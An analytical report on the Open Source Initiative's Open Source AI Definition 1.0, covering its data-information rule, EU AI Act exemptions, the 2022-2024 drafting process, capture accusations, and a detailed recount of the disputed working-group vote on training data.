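# The Open Source AI Definition: was the process captured, and was it legitimate?

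## What the definition requires and how it was written

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a standard for which artificial intelligence systems count as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit, published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, after two years of research and public drafting. To qualify, a developer must release the system's code and trained parameters and describe the training data in detail, but need not release the data itself. Critics blame this data rule on corporate sponsors and a badly run consultation, and say it suits companies that publish their models but keep their data secret. The OSI replies that the consultation was inclusive and that law and practice justify the rule.

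### Source code and its "preferred form"

The OSI has maintained the Open Source Definition for software since 1998. It lists the conditions that a software licence must meet. A licence is the legal text in which authors set out what others may do with their program. The OSI reviews licences against the list in public and publishes the names of those it approves, so companies and public bodies don't have to judge every licence themselves.

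Its authority comes from custom more than from law. In *International Authority & Recognition* (2015), the OSI points to the governments, multinational companies and software communities that rely on its definition and its approved licences. That is the OSI's own account, but others describe it in much the same way. FOSS Force, in *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026), reported that the open source world considers the OSI the ultimate arbiter of what is open source. The think tank Open Future, in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward*, argued that stewardship of the software definition gives the OSI a special status among the many groups working on openness in AI. (Open Future was no stranger to the process: its own Alek Tarkowski drafted a paper for one of the OSI's workshops.)

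The software definition is based on the four freedoms of the older free software movement: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Someone who has only the translated version can run the program but will struggle to modify it, even to fix a bug. So the Open Source Definition requires the source code, which must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". In practice this means whatever the original author would open to make a change.

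A machine-learning system has no single preferred form for making changes. Its developers run training code on training data to compute the weights, a very large set of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. More code, called inference code, then runs the finished model. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read them as one reads a program. The preferred form depends on the change someone wants to make. To teach a model a new task, an engineer usually starts from the weights and trains them a little further. To build a version that was never trained on certain private records, the engineer needs the training data. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI recalls that nobody had a clear answer when it took up the question.

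Many developers release only the model weights. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, describes open-weight models as ones that users can download, run and customise on their own. A model can fit this description even if its developer keeps the training code and data secret.

### The text of version 1.0

The Open Source Initiative's definition applies the four freedoms to AI systems almost word for word. It makes access to the preferred form for modifying a system a precondition for exercising those freedoms. For machine learning, that form must include code, parameters and "data information".

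The definition requires developers to release the complete source code used to train and run the system, under OSI-approved licences. This includes any code they wrote to filter the data, test the model or split text into the units it processes. The requirement goes further than the rule for software, which doesn't require an author to supply the compiler. The OSI explains in its FAQ that compilers are standardised, while training code is not.

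Parameters are the weights and other configuration settings, which developers must release under "OSI-approved terms". The OSI chose "terms" over "licences" because it is legally unsettled whether weights can be copyrighted, and some other legal instrument may turn out to work. Snapshots from intermediate stages of training appear in the text only as an example of what a release might include.

The OSI requires "data information" in place of the training data itself. Developers must describe the data in enough detail "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". They must say where all of it came from and how they obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. They must also list the data that is publicly available or supplied by third parties, for a fee or otherwise, and say where to get it. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a post about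 draft 0.0.8, the OSI compared this to a recipe that names every ingredient, the shop that sold it and the steps for preparing the dish.

How much detail is enough remains a matter of judgement. The text contains no test for "substantially equivalent", and the OSI explains "skilled person" only as someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the task. The draft referred to recreating the system "using the same or similar data", but the final version omits that phrase.

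A developer who offers only a model, or only weights, as "open source" must still supply the data information and the code that produced them, so releasing weights alone does not meet the definition. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, told BigDATAwire (2024) that the data rules go beyond what many ostensibly open source models offer, though the outlet also interpreted her as conceding that the rules were a compromise. The Mozilla Foundation was among the definition's first endorsers.

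The OSI sorts training data into four kinds according to what a developer can legally do with it. The requirements in its FAQ differ slightly from those in the definition.

| Kind of data | Meaning | What the FAQ asks | What version 1.0 asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, modify and reshare it | Share it | Describe it; if it is publicly available, list it and say where to get it |
| Public | Others can inspect it while it stays online | Disclose it and say where to get it | Describe it, list it and say where to get it |
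| Obtainable | Others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Disclose it and say where to get it | Describe it, list it and say where to get it |
| Unshareable | The developer cannot share it, for example because it identifies people | Describe it in detail | Describe it completely |

The last row is there for fields such as medicine. With a good enough description, a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

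The first row matters more for the dispute. Elsewhere the OSI has put its rule in strong terms, as "all the data that is legally shareable" in *How we passed the AI conundrums* and "Full dataset (unless legally impossible)" in *Data is the key to Open Source AI*. Neither phrase is in the definition. A company might own a body of text that it could lawfully publish but would rather not. If the text is not publicly available and no third party offers it, then on a plain reading of version 1.0 the company only has to describe it, while under the FAQ the company would have to share it. The FAQ is commentary, and a developer checking compliance would look to the definition.

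### What the label is worth in law

Calling a model open source brings it some of the goodwill that free software has earned among developers. It can also bring lighter legal duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence.

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open source models from only some of its duties. Providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can serve many different tasks, must keep technical documentation for regulators and inform the firms that build on their models. The European Commission's *Article 53* frees a provider from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission adds in its *General FAQ* that such providers need not appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it, and that the exemptions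 apply only if access to the model is not monetised. Every provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemptions do not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

This exemption is still in force. The amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change Article 53. A separate provision, shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts open source AI systems (as distinct from models) from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. The exemption for models now matters more because the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine model providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as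 Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Act does not borrow the OSI's definition. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) noted that it does not define "open source" at all, which leaves the Commission room to interpret the term. Under the Commission's subsequent guidelines, a licence that withholds any one of the rights to access, use, modify or redistribute does not qualify, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. But *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno³, points out that the Act's conditions do not guarantee access to training data. A model with a liberal licence, public weights and only a summary of its training data can therefore qualify for the exemption without meeting the OSAID. In the United States, Ramkumar reports, new federal guidelines on testing models before release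 exempt American models with open weights.

### The drafting, 2022 to 2024

Fear of what European regulators might do shaped the timetable of the Open Source Initiative (OSI). The OSI's final report on the process traces the work to 2022, when it ran podcasts and panel discussions called "Deep Dive: AI" and concluded that software licensing alone could not cover AI systems. At the start of 2023 it proposed a long public consultation to partner organisations, modelled on the one that had produced version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a leading free software licence. The consultation would have run through 2024 and finished in 2025. The OSI says the partners all thought this was too slow, because they worried that "open source AI" would become a generic phrase and that the EU would write a definition without them.

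The board set a deadline of October 2024 and attached two conditions. The definition's supporters had to include developers, deployers and end users of AI, as well as "subjects", the people affected by AI decisions. The definition also had to come with examples of real systems that already met it.

For the first condition, the Open Source Initiative's process page required the stable version to have at least five endorsers from each stakeholder group. The OSI's list of institutional endorsers at launch has six names under developers, five each under deployers and end users, and two under subjects. The OSI also names thirteen individuals without sorting them into groups, so it is hard to tell whether every group reached five.

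Public work began in earnest in mid-2023. BigDATAwire's *Rethinking Open for AI* (2023) recorded kickoff meetings in San Francisco in June and review workshops in Oregon, Switzerland and Spain over the following months. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, told the outlet that "we're just driving this conversation". That autumn the OSI hired Do Big Good, a firm specialising in co-design, in which the people a decision affects share in making it. The firm helped run workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa, where participants adapted the wording of the four freedoms to AI. The organisers did not ask participants to give their names and affiliations publicly, an omission the OSI later acknowledged and corrected in the next phases.

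People who could not travel complained that the workshops excluded them, and after one more session in California the process moved online. In February 2024, four working groups of volunteers each examined one system: Meta's language model Llama 2, the multilingual model BLOOM, the research model Pythia, and the computer vision project OpenCV. They voted on which components a developer must release. The count of those votes became one of the main points of dispute. The OSI incorporated the results into draft 0.0.6 on 10 March.

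From May to July, volunteers checked 13 systems against the drafts. This phase had to give the board examples of systems that met the definition. The OSI framed it as a test of whether a definition that did not require the training dataset would still include Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the US, and exclude Grok, Phi and Llama. This was a reasonable check on a rule already chosen, but it could not show that the rule was better than one requiring the data. The evidence was also thin, because most reviewers could not find enough documentation to finish. The OSI concluded that it should keep certifying licences and not certify individual AI systems.

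The Open Source Initiative described its position on training data as the most contentious outcome of the process. It held a workshop on the subject in Paris on 10 and 11 October 2024, with 18 participants from 15 countries. They discussed how developers should design and license datasets and how governments should regulate them. Their proposals went into a separate white paper. The definition's release did not depend on that paper, and version 1.0 came out 17 days after the workshop ended.

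The board had the final say, and it had approved a committee to oversee the drafting, approve the stable version and set rules for maintaining it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) presented the result at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh, on the board's schedule. The next version is still some way off. The OSI listed building consensus on it among the duties when it advertised for a new executive director. It announced in *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026) that it had held the first of a series of gatherings on the definition's future.

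## The critics' case and the OSI's defence

Most of the anger at the definition is about its data rule. Some critics think the OSI served its sponsors by adopting it, while others think the OSI ran a poor process but was within its rights. The OSI says a stricter rule would have left open source AI with almost nothing to work on.

### Capture, with and without bad faith

The most serious accusation, made by Sam Johnston in *The Missing Third Leg*, is that the OSI had apparently settled the outcome before hearing from the public. Johnston is a long-time developer of Debian, the volunteer-run version of Linux whose guidelines the OSI adapted into its software definition. He transcribed 18 of the OSI's online town halls. At the first, on 12 January 2024, someone asked about training data, and the answer already raised the possibility that a detailed description of the data might be enough. By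 Johnston's account, the OSI did not move "one millimeter" from that position all year, despite steady protest. He concluded that this was corporate capture and that the result reflected the views of sponsors such as Cisco and Google more than the community's.

The transcripts are weaker evidence than this suggests. In the passage Johnston quotes, the speaker is asking whether developers should release the full dataset or only a description. An organisation can raise an option in January and adopt it in October without having settled on it in the months between. Johnston also had a language model search the transcripts for signs of predetermined positions, and a search like that will probably find some. To prove his version, he would need a record of an early decision and some sign that sponsors had asked for it, but his post has neither. He also acknowledges a stake in the outcome, because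 he was building an open source AI project and expected to compete with products that carried the same label without releasing their data.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, wrote that the OSI "seems to have been co-opted by industry players" who want both secrecy and the label. This is a looser claim than Johnston's, because pressure at any point in the two years would make it true. It still requires some pressure, though, and Schneier names no company or occasion. He seems to infer the motive from the result. He argues that developers program a neural network through its training data, so the data is the source code and a definition that leaves it out makes no sense. He also wrote that the definition allows secret "mechanisms", which is hard to reconcile with its requirement for the complete training code.

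The OSI's Stefano Maffulli replied in the comments under Schneier's post that companies like Meta were "vehemently opposing" the definition. Open Future also reported that Meta had publicly rejected it. This is evidence against capture by Meta. It is weaker evidence against capture by industry in general, because a company can dislike the definition's code rule and still welcome its data rule.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, makes a version of the critics' case in which everyone could have acted honestly. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) argues that the OSI's basic mistake was to decide that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. In 2024 there were only a few large generative systems to study, and their makers had already chosen what to release and what to withhold.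 A definition fitted to those systems would tend to accept their makers' habits as the norm, and would give more weight to the people who stood to profit from the label. Kühn contrasts this with the software definition, which came at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted programs such as the GNU C compiler. He wanted the OSI to publish "recommendations" and thinks a proper answer will take at least a decade.

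Kühn's argument needs much less evidence. The Open Source Initiative's own final report confirms that the board demanded examples "rooted in current practice". It's less clear that this demand decided the data rule. Stephen O'Grady, an industry analyst whose article Johnston discusses in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, expected "few existing systems" to qualify if developers had to release full datasets, but those few might have been enough to meet the board's demand.

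The results of the Open Source Initiative's review also fit Kühn's account better than Johnston's. The systems that passed were Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from AI2, Amber and CrystalCoder from LLM360, and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components. Of the two sponsors Johnston names, only Google had a model that passed. If sponsors bought the definition, most of them gained little from it at launch, though they may have cared more about avoiding a stricter rule than about passing this one.

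Bruce Perens, who co-founded the OSI and wrote its software definition, objects to the content of the rule and says less about motives. In a comment reported in FOSS Force's *Will Partnership With Eclipse Help OSI Come to Its Senses*, he argued that the OSI could have applied the old definition to both the software and the training data, treating the data as source code. A year later he told FOSS Force that most AI vendors had not accepted the OSI as an authority, and that companies were still calling things open source that were not.

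### A decision the OSI was entitled to make

Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer science professor at Télécom Paris, was in the working group that examined Llama 2. He voted that people need the training data to study and modify a system, but the other side prevailed. In the forum thread *We heard you*, he still called the OSI's choice a political decision that it was "entirely entitled to make", and a pragmatic one in the organisation's tradition. He did not accept that there had been a consensus, because he read the votes as an even split. He also thought voting was a bad way to settle complex technical matters.

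Zacchiroli (2024) saw real value in the definition. In *Re: Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, posted to Debian's mailing list, he wrote that for Llama to qualify, Meta would have to drop the restrictions in its licence and release its entire training pipeline under open source terms. He said the licence change alone would be good for the world. His main complaint was about the name, because he wanted to keep "open source AI" for systems whose training data is available and use another label for the rest.

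Karsten Wade, who had been a volunteer reviewer of Grok, described how two labels might work in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*. A system would earn "D+" if its developer released everything, including the training data, under open terms. It would earn "D-" if the developer released everything else but could not release the data for reasons outside its control, such as privacy law. A system would get neither label if its developer had the right to release the data but chose not to, perhaps to stay ahead of competitors. Even "D-" was therefore stricter than version 1.0, which lets a company withhold text that it owns and could lawfully publish.

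To get a D-, developers would have to fill in and publish a checklist of their reasons, and they would lose the licence if any answer proved false. Wade took the idea from software projects, where contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. Other participants doubted that anyone could check the answers. One worried that companies would pass off commercial reasons as ethical ones. Another pointed out that a dishonest developer could claim a D+ by publishing a different dataset from the one it had used. A supporter thought the scheme would still help, because developers with a D- would have a reason to work towards a D+.

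Wade withdrew the proposal himself. He had come to think that developers would drop the "D-" and just say "open source AI", and the OSI has no trademark it could use to stop them. He also expected that for every honest medical project, many companies would claim the exception and ask the public to trust them. He now thought that projects that could not release their data should settle for saying that their code and weights were open.

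Open Future still judged that a tiered standard would have been the easiest solution. It pointed to the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which has three tiers and uses data as a main criterion for separating them. The OSI wanted a plain yes or no, so that anyone could tell which systems complied. That's a fair reason for having one threshold, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be or what to call the systems that meet it.

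*Open Source When We Say So*, by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, raises a problem for the idea that the OSI was simply entitled to decide. It points out that the software definition never mentions the OSI, whereas version 1.0 of the AI definition requires "OSI-approved" licences and terms. A developer could release everything under a new and perfectly free licence and still not qualify until the OSI approved it. Making oneself the gatekeeper for other people's work takes more justification than publishing a definition, which anyone may do. Mitchell also thought that any claim to consensus was already dead.

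### The reasons for not requiring the data

Maffulli gave the OSI's fullest legal argument in *For the good of us all*, an essay for All Things Open. European copyright law has exceptions that allow developers to copy protected works to train AI, but not to redistribute them. If the definition required developers to publish their datasets, they would have to break the law or do without material that they may lawfully use and that their closed competitors would go on using. Maffulli added that large corporations can afford to deal with such legal problems and small developers can't.

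Medical records are the OSI's favourite example. A team that trains a system to recognise bone cancer may be unable to share its X-rays, but another hospital can retrain the system on its own X-rays, and the OSI would still call the slightly different result open source. If the definition admitted only systems trained on freely distributable data, it would confine open source AI to a niche, because such data is a tiny fraction of what a powerful model needs. The definition is meant as a minimum, so buyers who want more can add their own conditions.

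The Open Source Initiative also cites Emacs as a precedent. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, wrote this text editor when there was no complete free operating system to run it on. Emacs on a Mac depends on Apple's proprietary libraries, yet nobody denies that Emacs is open source. Johnston replied in *Squaring the Circle* that one can run Emacs on a Mac and verify what it does, whereas a model's output depends on its training data in a way that an editor's does not depend on the system libraries. I think the analogy is also weak because the exception in Stallman's licence, which Maffulli quotes, covers components that normally come with the operating system. Thousands of programs share these general-purpose components, while a training dataset is usually much more specific to the model.

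Mo Zhou, another member of the Llama 2 group, gave more practical reasons for wanting the original data. Zhou had earlier coined the term "ToxicCandy" for models with an open licence and hidden training data. In a reply to Johnston, he explained that researchers normally reproduce a published model, check that it performs as reported, change something and measure the difference. If they have to use different data, any improvement may come from the data and not from the change. And if the company behind the model goes out of business, nobody else can rebuild the model to maintain it.

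Researchers can partly get round this by using the released code to train both the original and modified versions on the same new data, then comparing them. This is a valid experiment, but it requires an extra training run, and few people could afford even one for a large model. It also can't show whether the published results were right or why the released model behaves as it does. Zhou says in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024) that if a model started to insert advertisements or produce toxic text, outsiders could not diagnose or remove the fault. This overstates the problem a little, since they could retrain the weights to suppress the behaviour, but they would struggle to find its cause.

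Even with the data, which a faithful rebuild requires, a model would not be fully reproducible. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists other things that affect the final weights, including the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the type of chip. Hatta, who took part in the OSI's Paris workshop on data, notes that even the top tier of the Linux Foundation's framework does not guarantee identical weights. Brockmeier (2024), in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, reports that the OSI's vice chair, Thierry Carrez, said rebuilding a model is not a practical goal if only a handful of companies and governments can afford it.

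In *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, Johnston proposed a compromise on the copyright problem. Developers would have to use data that others can obtain, but the data would not need an open licence. His example was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Its operators don't own the copyright in the pages and can't license them, but anyone can download the archive for free. Developers would only have to point to it, so they would not break the ban on redistributing works. One reply noted that Debian and others still could not count on a right to redistribute the data. Johnston also accepted that a system would lose its open source status if its data disappeared.

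Wade turned much the same idea into a draft in *Proposal to achieve consensus for the 1.0 release*. Version 1.0 would cover only systems trained on open or public data, leaving paid-for and unshareable data to version 1.1. Wade argued that the OSI could loosen the definition later but would find it very hard to tighten it.

The OSI refused. In the same thread, its representative called Wade's plan a tactical mistake that would confine open source AI to a niche, and said that nearly three years of discussion had produced nothing better than the existing text. He responded to the danger of getting stuck with a loose rule by noting that both the free software definition and the OSI's own had gained a clause after they first appeared. That's a reasonable reply, although few people relied on those definitions at the time.

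The niche argument is weaker against this proposal. The OSI had made it against a rule that allowed only freely distributable data. Wade would also have allowed public web data, which Open Future says almost all open model projects depend on. Version 1.0 already requires developers to list their public data and say where to get it. For a model trained only on public web pages, Johnston's rule and the OSI's require nearly the same thing. They differ over systems trained on data that is private or for sale.

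The argument therefore depends mostly on the medical case. In Wade's thread, the OSI's representative said that the OSI had never accepted limiting open source to a few fields of use, and that the two sides should agree to disagree. One participant objected that researchers already train useful medical models on published clinical trials and public databases of chemical compounds. Another compared the hospital to a defence contractor whose secrecy agreements forbid it to publish its source code. Those agreements would not be a reason for the OSI to call the contractor's program open source.

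I find the medical argument for some exception persuasive. Schneier also thinks the OSI has a point here, though he would call the result "open weights". But the argument only justifies withholding data that a developer cannot share, not data that a company could publish but would rather not. Wade's D- tier shows that the OSI could have distinguished the two cases in principle, though the distinction would not have been easy to enforce.

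### Three tests of legitimacy

The two sides also judge the process by different standards. In *We heard you*, Johnston borrowed the "rough consensus" rule of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Under this rule, a majority cannot simply outvote an objection. The group has to consider it honestly and find that other reasons outweigh it. People who stop objecting because they are tired do not count as agreeing. The group can still go ahead over objectors' protests once it has answered them.

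By that standard the OSI did better than Johnston allows, but not well. It published reasons, many of them good, for rejecting a rule that all data must be open. It responded less fully to the later compromise. One participant in Wade's thread suggested a narrower exception for medical systems, under which developers would have to prove that nobody could reconstruct the patients' data from the model. The OSI's representative said he shared the underlying concerns but that more debate would only delay the release.

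The OSI judges the process by how broadly it represented people. Its chair, Carlo Piana, called the process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair" in BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024). The OSI counts more than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries, over 30% of them women, transgender or nonbinary and over 40% Black, indigenous or other people of colour. Do Big Good, the firm that ran the process, sought out people whom technical standards bodies usually miss. Rahmat Akintola, who leads a programme for women in machine learning in Accra, joined a working group this way and later volunteered to present the definition at a major African AI conference. Carrez told the audience at Brockmeier's session that the OSI's traditional constituency had been heard but were "just not the only voices", and that this had caused some of the frustration.

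These are real achievements, and critics of the process tend to overlook them. But a headcount doesn't measure how much difference the participants made.

Kühn wants something closer to the consent of the people affected. Where, he wrote, were the painters, novelists, actors, musicians and poets whose work goes into training sets? The OSI's plan included such people in its category of "subjects", which expressly covers content creators. But the OSI reports that nearly all its volunteers were subjects, because it counts anyone whose data has been used upstream or downstream. By that definition, almost any group of people would qualify. The published lists of working-group members give affiliations with universities, companies, public bodies and technical projects, and they identify no member as an artist or writer.

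Artists might not have sided with the critics. A novelist who objects to an AI company copying her books may object even more to a rule that makes the company hand out the copies. Kühn himself is unsure where the line on training data should fall, but he argues that programmers should not draw it alone.

A process can pass one of these tests and fail another. Engineers on a mailing list could answer every technical objection without hearing from the novelists whose work is used as training data, and a working group with members from thirty countries could outvote a sound objection without answering it. The OSI did well on geographic and demographic diversity, less well on answering objections, and poorly on consulting the people who made the training data. Zacchiroli's defence doesn't depend on any of the three, because he thinks the OSI had the authority to decide even without agreement.

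These positions differ on two questions of fact. The first is what the working groups' vote in early 2024 showed. The OSI took it as a sign that training data was not clearly essential, Zacchiroli saw an even split, and by Johnston's count the result favoured requiring the data. The second is whom the OSI answers to. Zacchiroli's view that the OSI was entitled to decide looks strong if its members can hold it to account. If it depends mainly on its sponsors, Johnston and Schneier have a better case than they made in their posts.

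## The working-group vote on training data

In early 2024 about thirty volunteers voted on what a developer must release for an AI system to count as open source. Training data finished just below the OSI's cut-off, and the next draft did not require it. Seven months later Sam Johnston showed that the OSI had added up the votes wrongly. The OSI admitted the mistake, but correcting it changes less than Johnston thought.

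### The ballot and the scale

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) recruited some voters through public calls on its forum and mailing list. Mer Joyce, who founded Do Big Good, and a colleague approached others directly. Each group also included one or two people who had built its system or advised on it, according to *Report on working group recommendations*, the forum post that announced the results. The OSI's final list has 32 members: eight each for Llama 2 and BLOOM, six for Pythia and ten for OpenCV.

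The choice of systems puzzled some people on the forum. Llama 2 and BLOOM had restrictive licences, so neither could have qualified, whatever its developers released. One participant asked why the OSI hadn't picked Mistral, which had published models under a standard open source licence. The OSI replied that it wanted a variety of approaches, and that adding more systems would teach it little because the votes had been much the same for all four, although the votes on training data had in fact differed between systems.

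Members worked through a list of components from an early version of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. For each component, they said whether someone needs it to use, study, modify or share the system, so one member could give a component up to four votes. The groups also had short explanations of these freedoms. In *Report from BLOOM working group*, "use" means giving BLOOM an input and getting an output, and "modify" means getting a different output, for instance by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights, so a member who followed that wording could decide that training data isn't needed to "modify" BLOOM and still believe that nobody could rebuild the model without it.

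Joyce added up the votes from all four groups and calculated the mean number of votes per component, which she called μ. She then sorted the components by how far their totals were above or below μ.

| Votes | Label | Components the OSI put there |
|---|---|---|
| 2μ or more | Required | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; model architecture; model parameters; supporting libraries and tools |
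| 1.5μ to 2μ | Likely required | Data preprocessing code |
| μ to 1.5μ | Maybe required | Training data; testing data; usage documentation; research paper |
| 0.5μ to μ | Likely not required | Validation data; benchmarking data; other data documentation; model card; evaluation code |
| Below 0.5μ | Not required | Data card; technical report; sample outputs; four others |

Draft 0.0.6 required everything down to "likely required" and nothing below it. Joyce devised the scale after compiling the votes, and the cutoff came later still. When Zacchiroli asked on the forum what would happen to the middle categories, the answer was that there was "a pretty big drop-off" after data preprocessing code, so this "felt like a reasonable place to draw the line". *Mer Joyce*, the OSI's later profile of the facilitator, described four of the five categories but left out "maybe", which included training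 data.

### The -1 votes

Johnston challenged the result in September 2024. He wrote in *We heard you* that 16 of the invited experts had voted for training data at least once, which would be exactly half of the OSI's final list. An OSI representative answered that training data had received only 20 votes and was a "maybe". Johnston then recounted the votes from the OSI's spreadsheet, checked the result against the four groups' reports, and got 28.

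| Votes for training data | Use | Study | Modify | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 group | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pythia group | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenCV group | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| BLOOM group | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Johnston's total | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 28 |
| The OSI's first figure | 1 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 20 |

The OSI's representative said that members could vote +1 for "required", 0 for neutral or -1 for "not necessary", and suggested as an explanation that Johnston might have ignored the -1 votes. He had, because he could find them only in the records of the Llama 2 group, the only group that had been able to cast them. Since the OSI pooled the votes, a -1 from that group cancelled a +1 from another group, whose members could not cast a -1 in return.

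Two members of the Llama 2 group worked for Meta. Johnston reported that one of them, a lawyer, had voted every time against requiring data. Another critic charged in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* that the OSI had enabled Meta employees to cancel other voices and so keep training data out of the definition.

The individual votes don't fit that story very well. Members had voted under their initials, so Johnston could see who had cancelled which votes. In *We heard you*, he found that Zacchiroli had cast only 25 votes in favour across all the components and cancelled 49, more than the 43 cancelled by everyone else in the group combined. Maffulli, the OSI's director, had also cancelled more votes than he cast.

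Zacchiroli, who had wanted training data to be required, was taken aback. He hadn't had time to check Johnston's figures, but said that if they were right, "the chosen voting system was nonsense".

The two counts suggest how someone who wanted the data could have hurt its chances. Five of the eight missing votes are under "use". Someone can think the data essential for studying a model and also think that nobody needs it just to run one. If that person recorded the second opinion as a -1, it cancelled another member's vote and lowered the data's total. (The counts don't reconcile perfectly. If Meta's lawyer had voted against the data under every freedom, "modify" should have lost at least one vote too, and it lost none.)

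The timing also makes a deliberate manoeuvre less likely. In a statement that the OSI posted to *We heard you*, Joyce said she had dropped the negative option after the Llama 2 group because it was making the voting too complicated. To exploit that option, Meta's employees would have had to know that later groups would vote without it and that the OSI would then add all the votes together. Nobody has produced evidence that they knew either. According to the record, the organisers changed the ballot partway through and forgot about the change when they added up the votes.

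The OSI apologised in the same post, writing that "Sam's analysis is correct" and that every -1 should have counted as 0. Johnston thanked the OSI for its candour and apologised for pressing so hard. He said he always assumed good faith unless proven otherwise and had suspected a cause of this kind.

The apology left open what the corrected vote meant for training data. One critic wrote in *Case-in-Point* that with the error fixed, the process "leads to requiring to share such data". The Open Source Initiative took the opposite view in its final report, calling the error "an oversight that didn't impact the result". It said it had removed the -1 votes, recounted and got the same results, but the report gave no new totals.

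### Checking the recount

Johnston's posts contain enough numbers to test both claims. The calculations below are this report's own, based on the totals he published for 27 components in *We heard you*.

Those totals add up to 529 votes, so μ is 529 divided by 27, or 19.6. A component needs 29.4 votes to be "likely required" and 39.2 to be "required". Training data has 28 votes, or 1.43μ, which makes it a "maybe". Two more votes would have made it "likely required".

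The correction has so little effect because the -1 votes had also lowered the mean. By Johnston's count, the Llama 2 group cancelled 92 votes. Subtracting those from the total of 529 leaves 437, for an old mean of about 16.2, so the OSI's original 20 votes for training data come to 1.24μ. Restoring the cancelled votes raises training data by 40%, but it also raises the mean by about 21%. Anyone who compares the new 28 with the old mean gets 1.73μ and concludes that training data should have been included.

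Johnston may have made this slip in *We heard you*. He argued that people often treat training and testing data as one thing, and that combining them would add four votes and make the data "required". But that total of 32 votes is only 1.63μ on the corrected mean, whereas on the old mean it is 1.98μ, which is close to what he claimed.

Johnston still had a point, because 1.63μ is "likely required", and draft 0.0.6 required the components in that band. On his list, combining the two kinds of data would have put them into the definition. But that result depends on how the other components are grouped. Johnston's list has 27 rows, including some that the OSI had merged. The OSI put training, validation and testing code together, and did the same with libraries and supporting tools and with two rows for evaluation results, which left 22 rows. Spreading the same number of votes over fewer rows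 raises the mean, so every component needs more votes to reach a given band.

| Grouping | Rows | μ | Votes for the data | Multiple of μ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston's list | 27 | 19.6 | 28 | 1.43 | Maybe |
| The OSI's grouping | 22 | 24.0 | 28 | 1.16 | Maybe |
| Johnston's list, with training and testing data as one row | 26 | 19.5 | 32 | 1.64 | Likely |
| The OSI's grouping, with training and testing data as one row | 21 | 24.1 | 32 | 1.33 | Maybe |

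(The means for the OSI's grouping are a little too high, because simple addition counts a member twice if she voted for, say, both training code and testing code. But even if every vote in the smaller merged rows were a duplicate, the mean over 22 rows would be 21.5, and 28 votes would still be a "maybe".)

Johnston also argued that training code had scored lower than training data, with 25 votes to 28, and yet the OSI required the code. This comparison doesn't work because the 25 votes are for a row called "training, validation and testing code", which only some groups had on their ballots. The BLOOM group gave that row 12 votes. According to *Report from Pythia working group*, the Pythia group voted on the three kinds of code separately, giving 7 votes to training code, 4 to test code and 3 to validation code. Johnston's list also has separate rows for these, with 13, 4 and 4 votes. Adding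 only the 13 for training code brings the code's total to 38, and adding all three rows brings it to 46, both higher than the total for training data.

The OSI is right that its mistake didn't change the label on training data. But "the same results" is too strong for the vote as a whole, at least on Johnston's totals. Model architecture drops from "required" to "likely required" under either grouping. Data preprocessing code, which draft 0.0.6 required, drops to 1.46μ on the OSI's 22 rows, just below the cutoff, but stays above it on Johnston's 27.

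Johnston objected in *We heard you* that the organisers had drawn the line between required components and the rest by eye. He proposed k-means clustering, a statistical method that sorts numbers into a chosen number of groups of similar values. With two groups, training data fell into the upper one. He preferred two because a component is either required or it isn't. But the upper group also included usage documentation, benchmarking data and the research paper, and few people would say that a program needs a research paper to be open source. With three groups, training data fell into the middle one and the top group ended at data preprocessing code, exactly where the OSI had drawn its line. The method doesn't settle how many groups to use, so the result still depends on a judgement.

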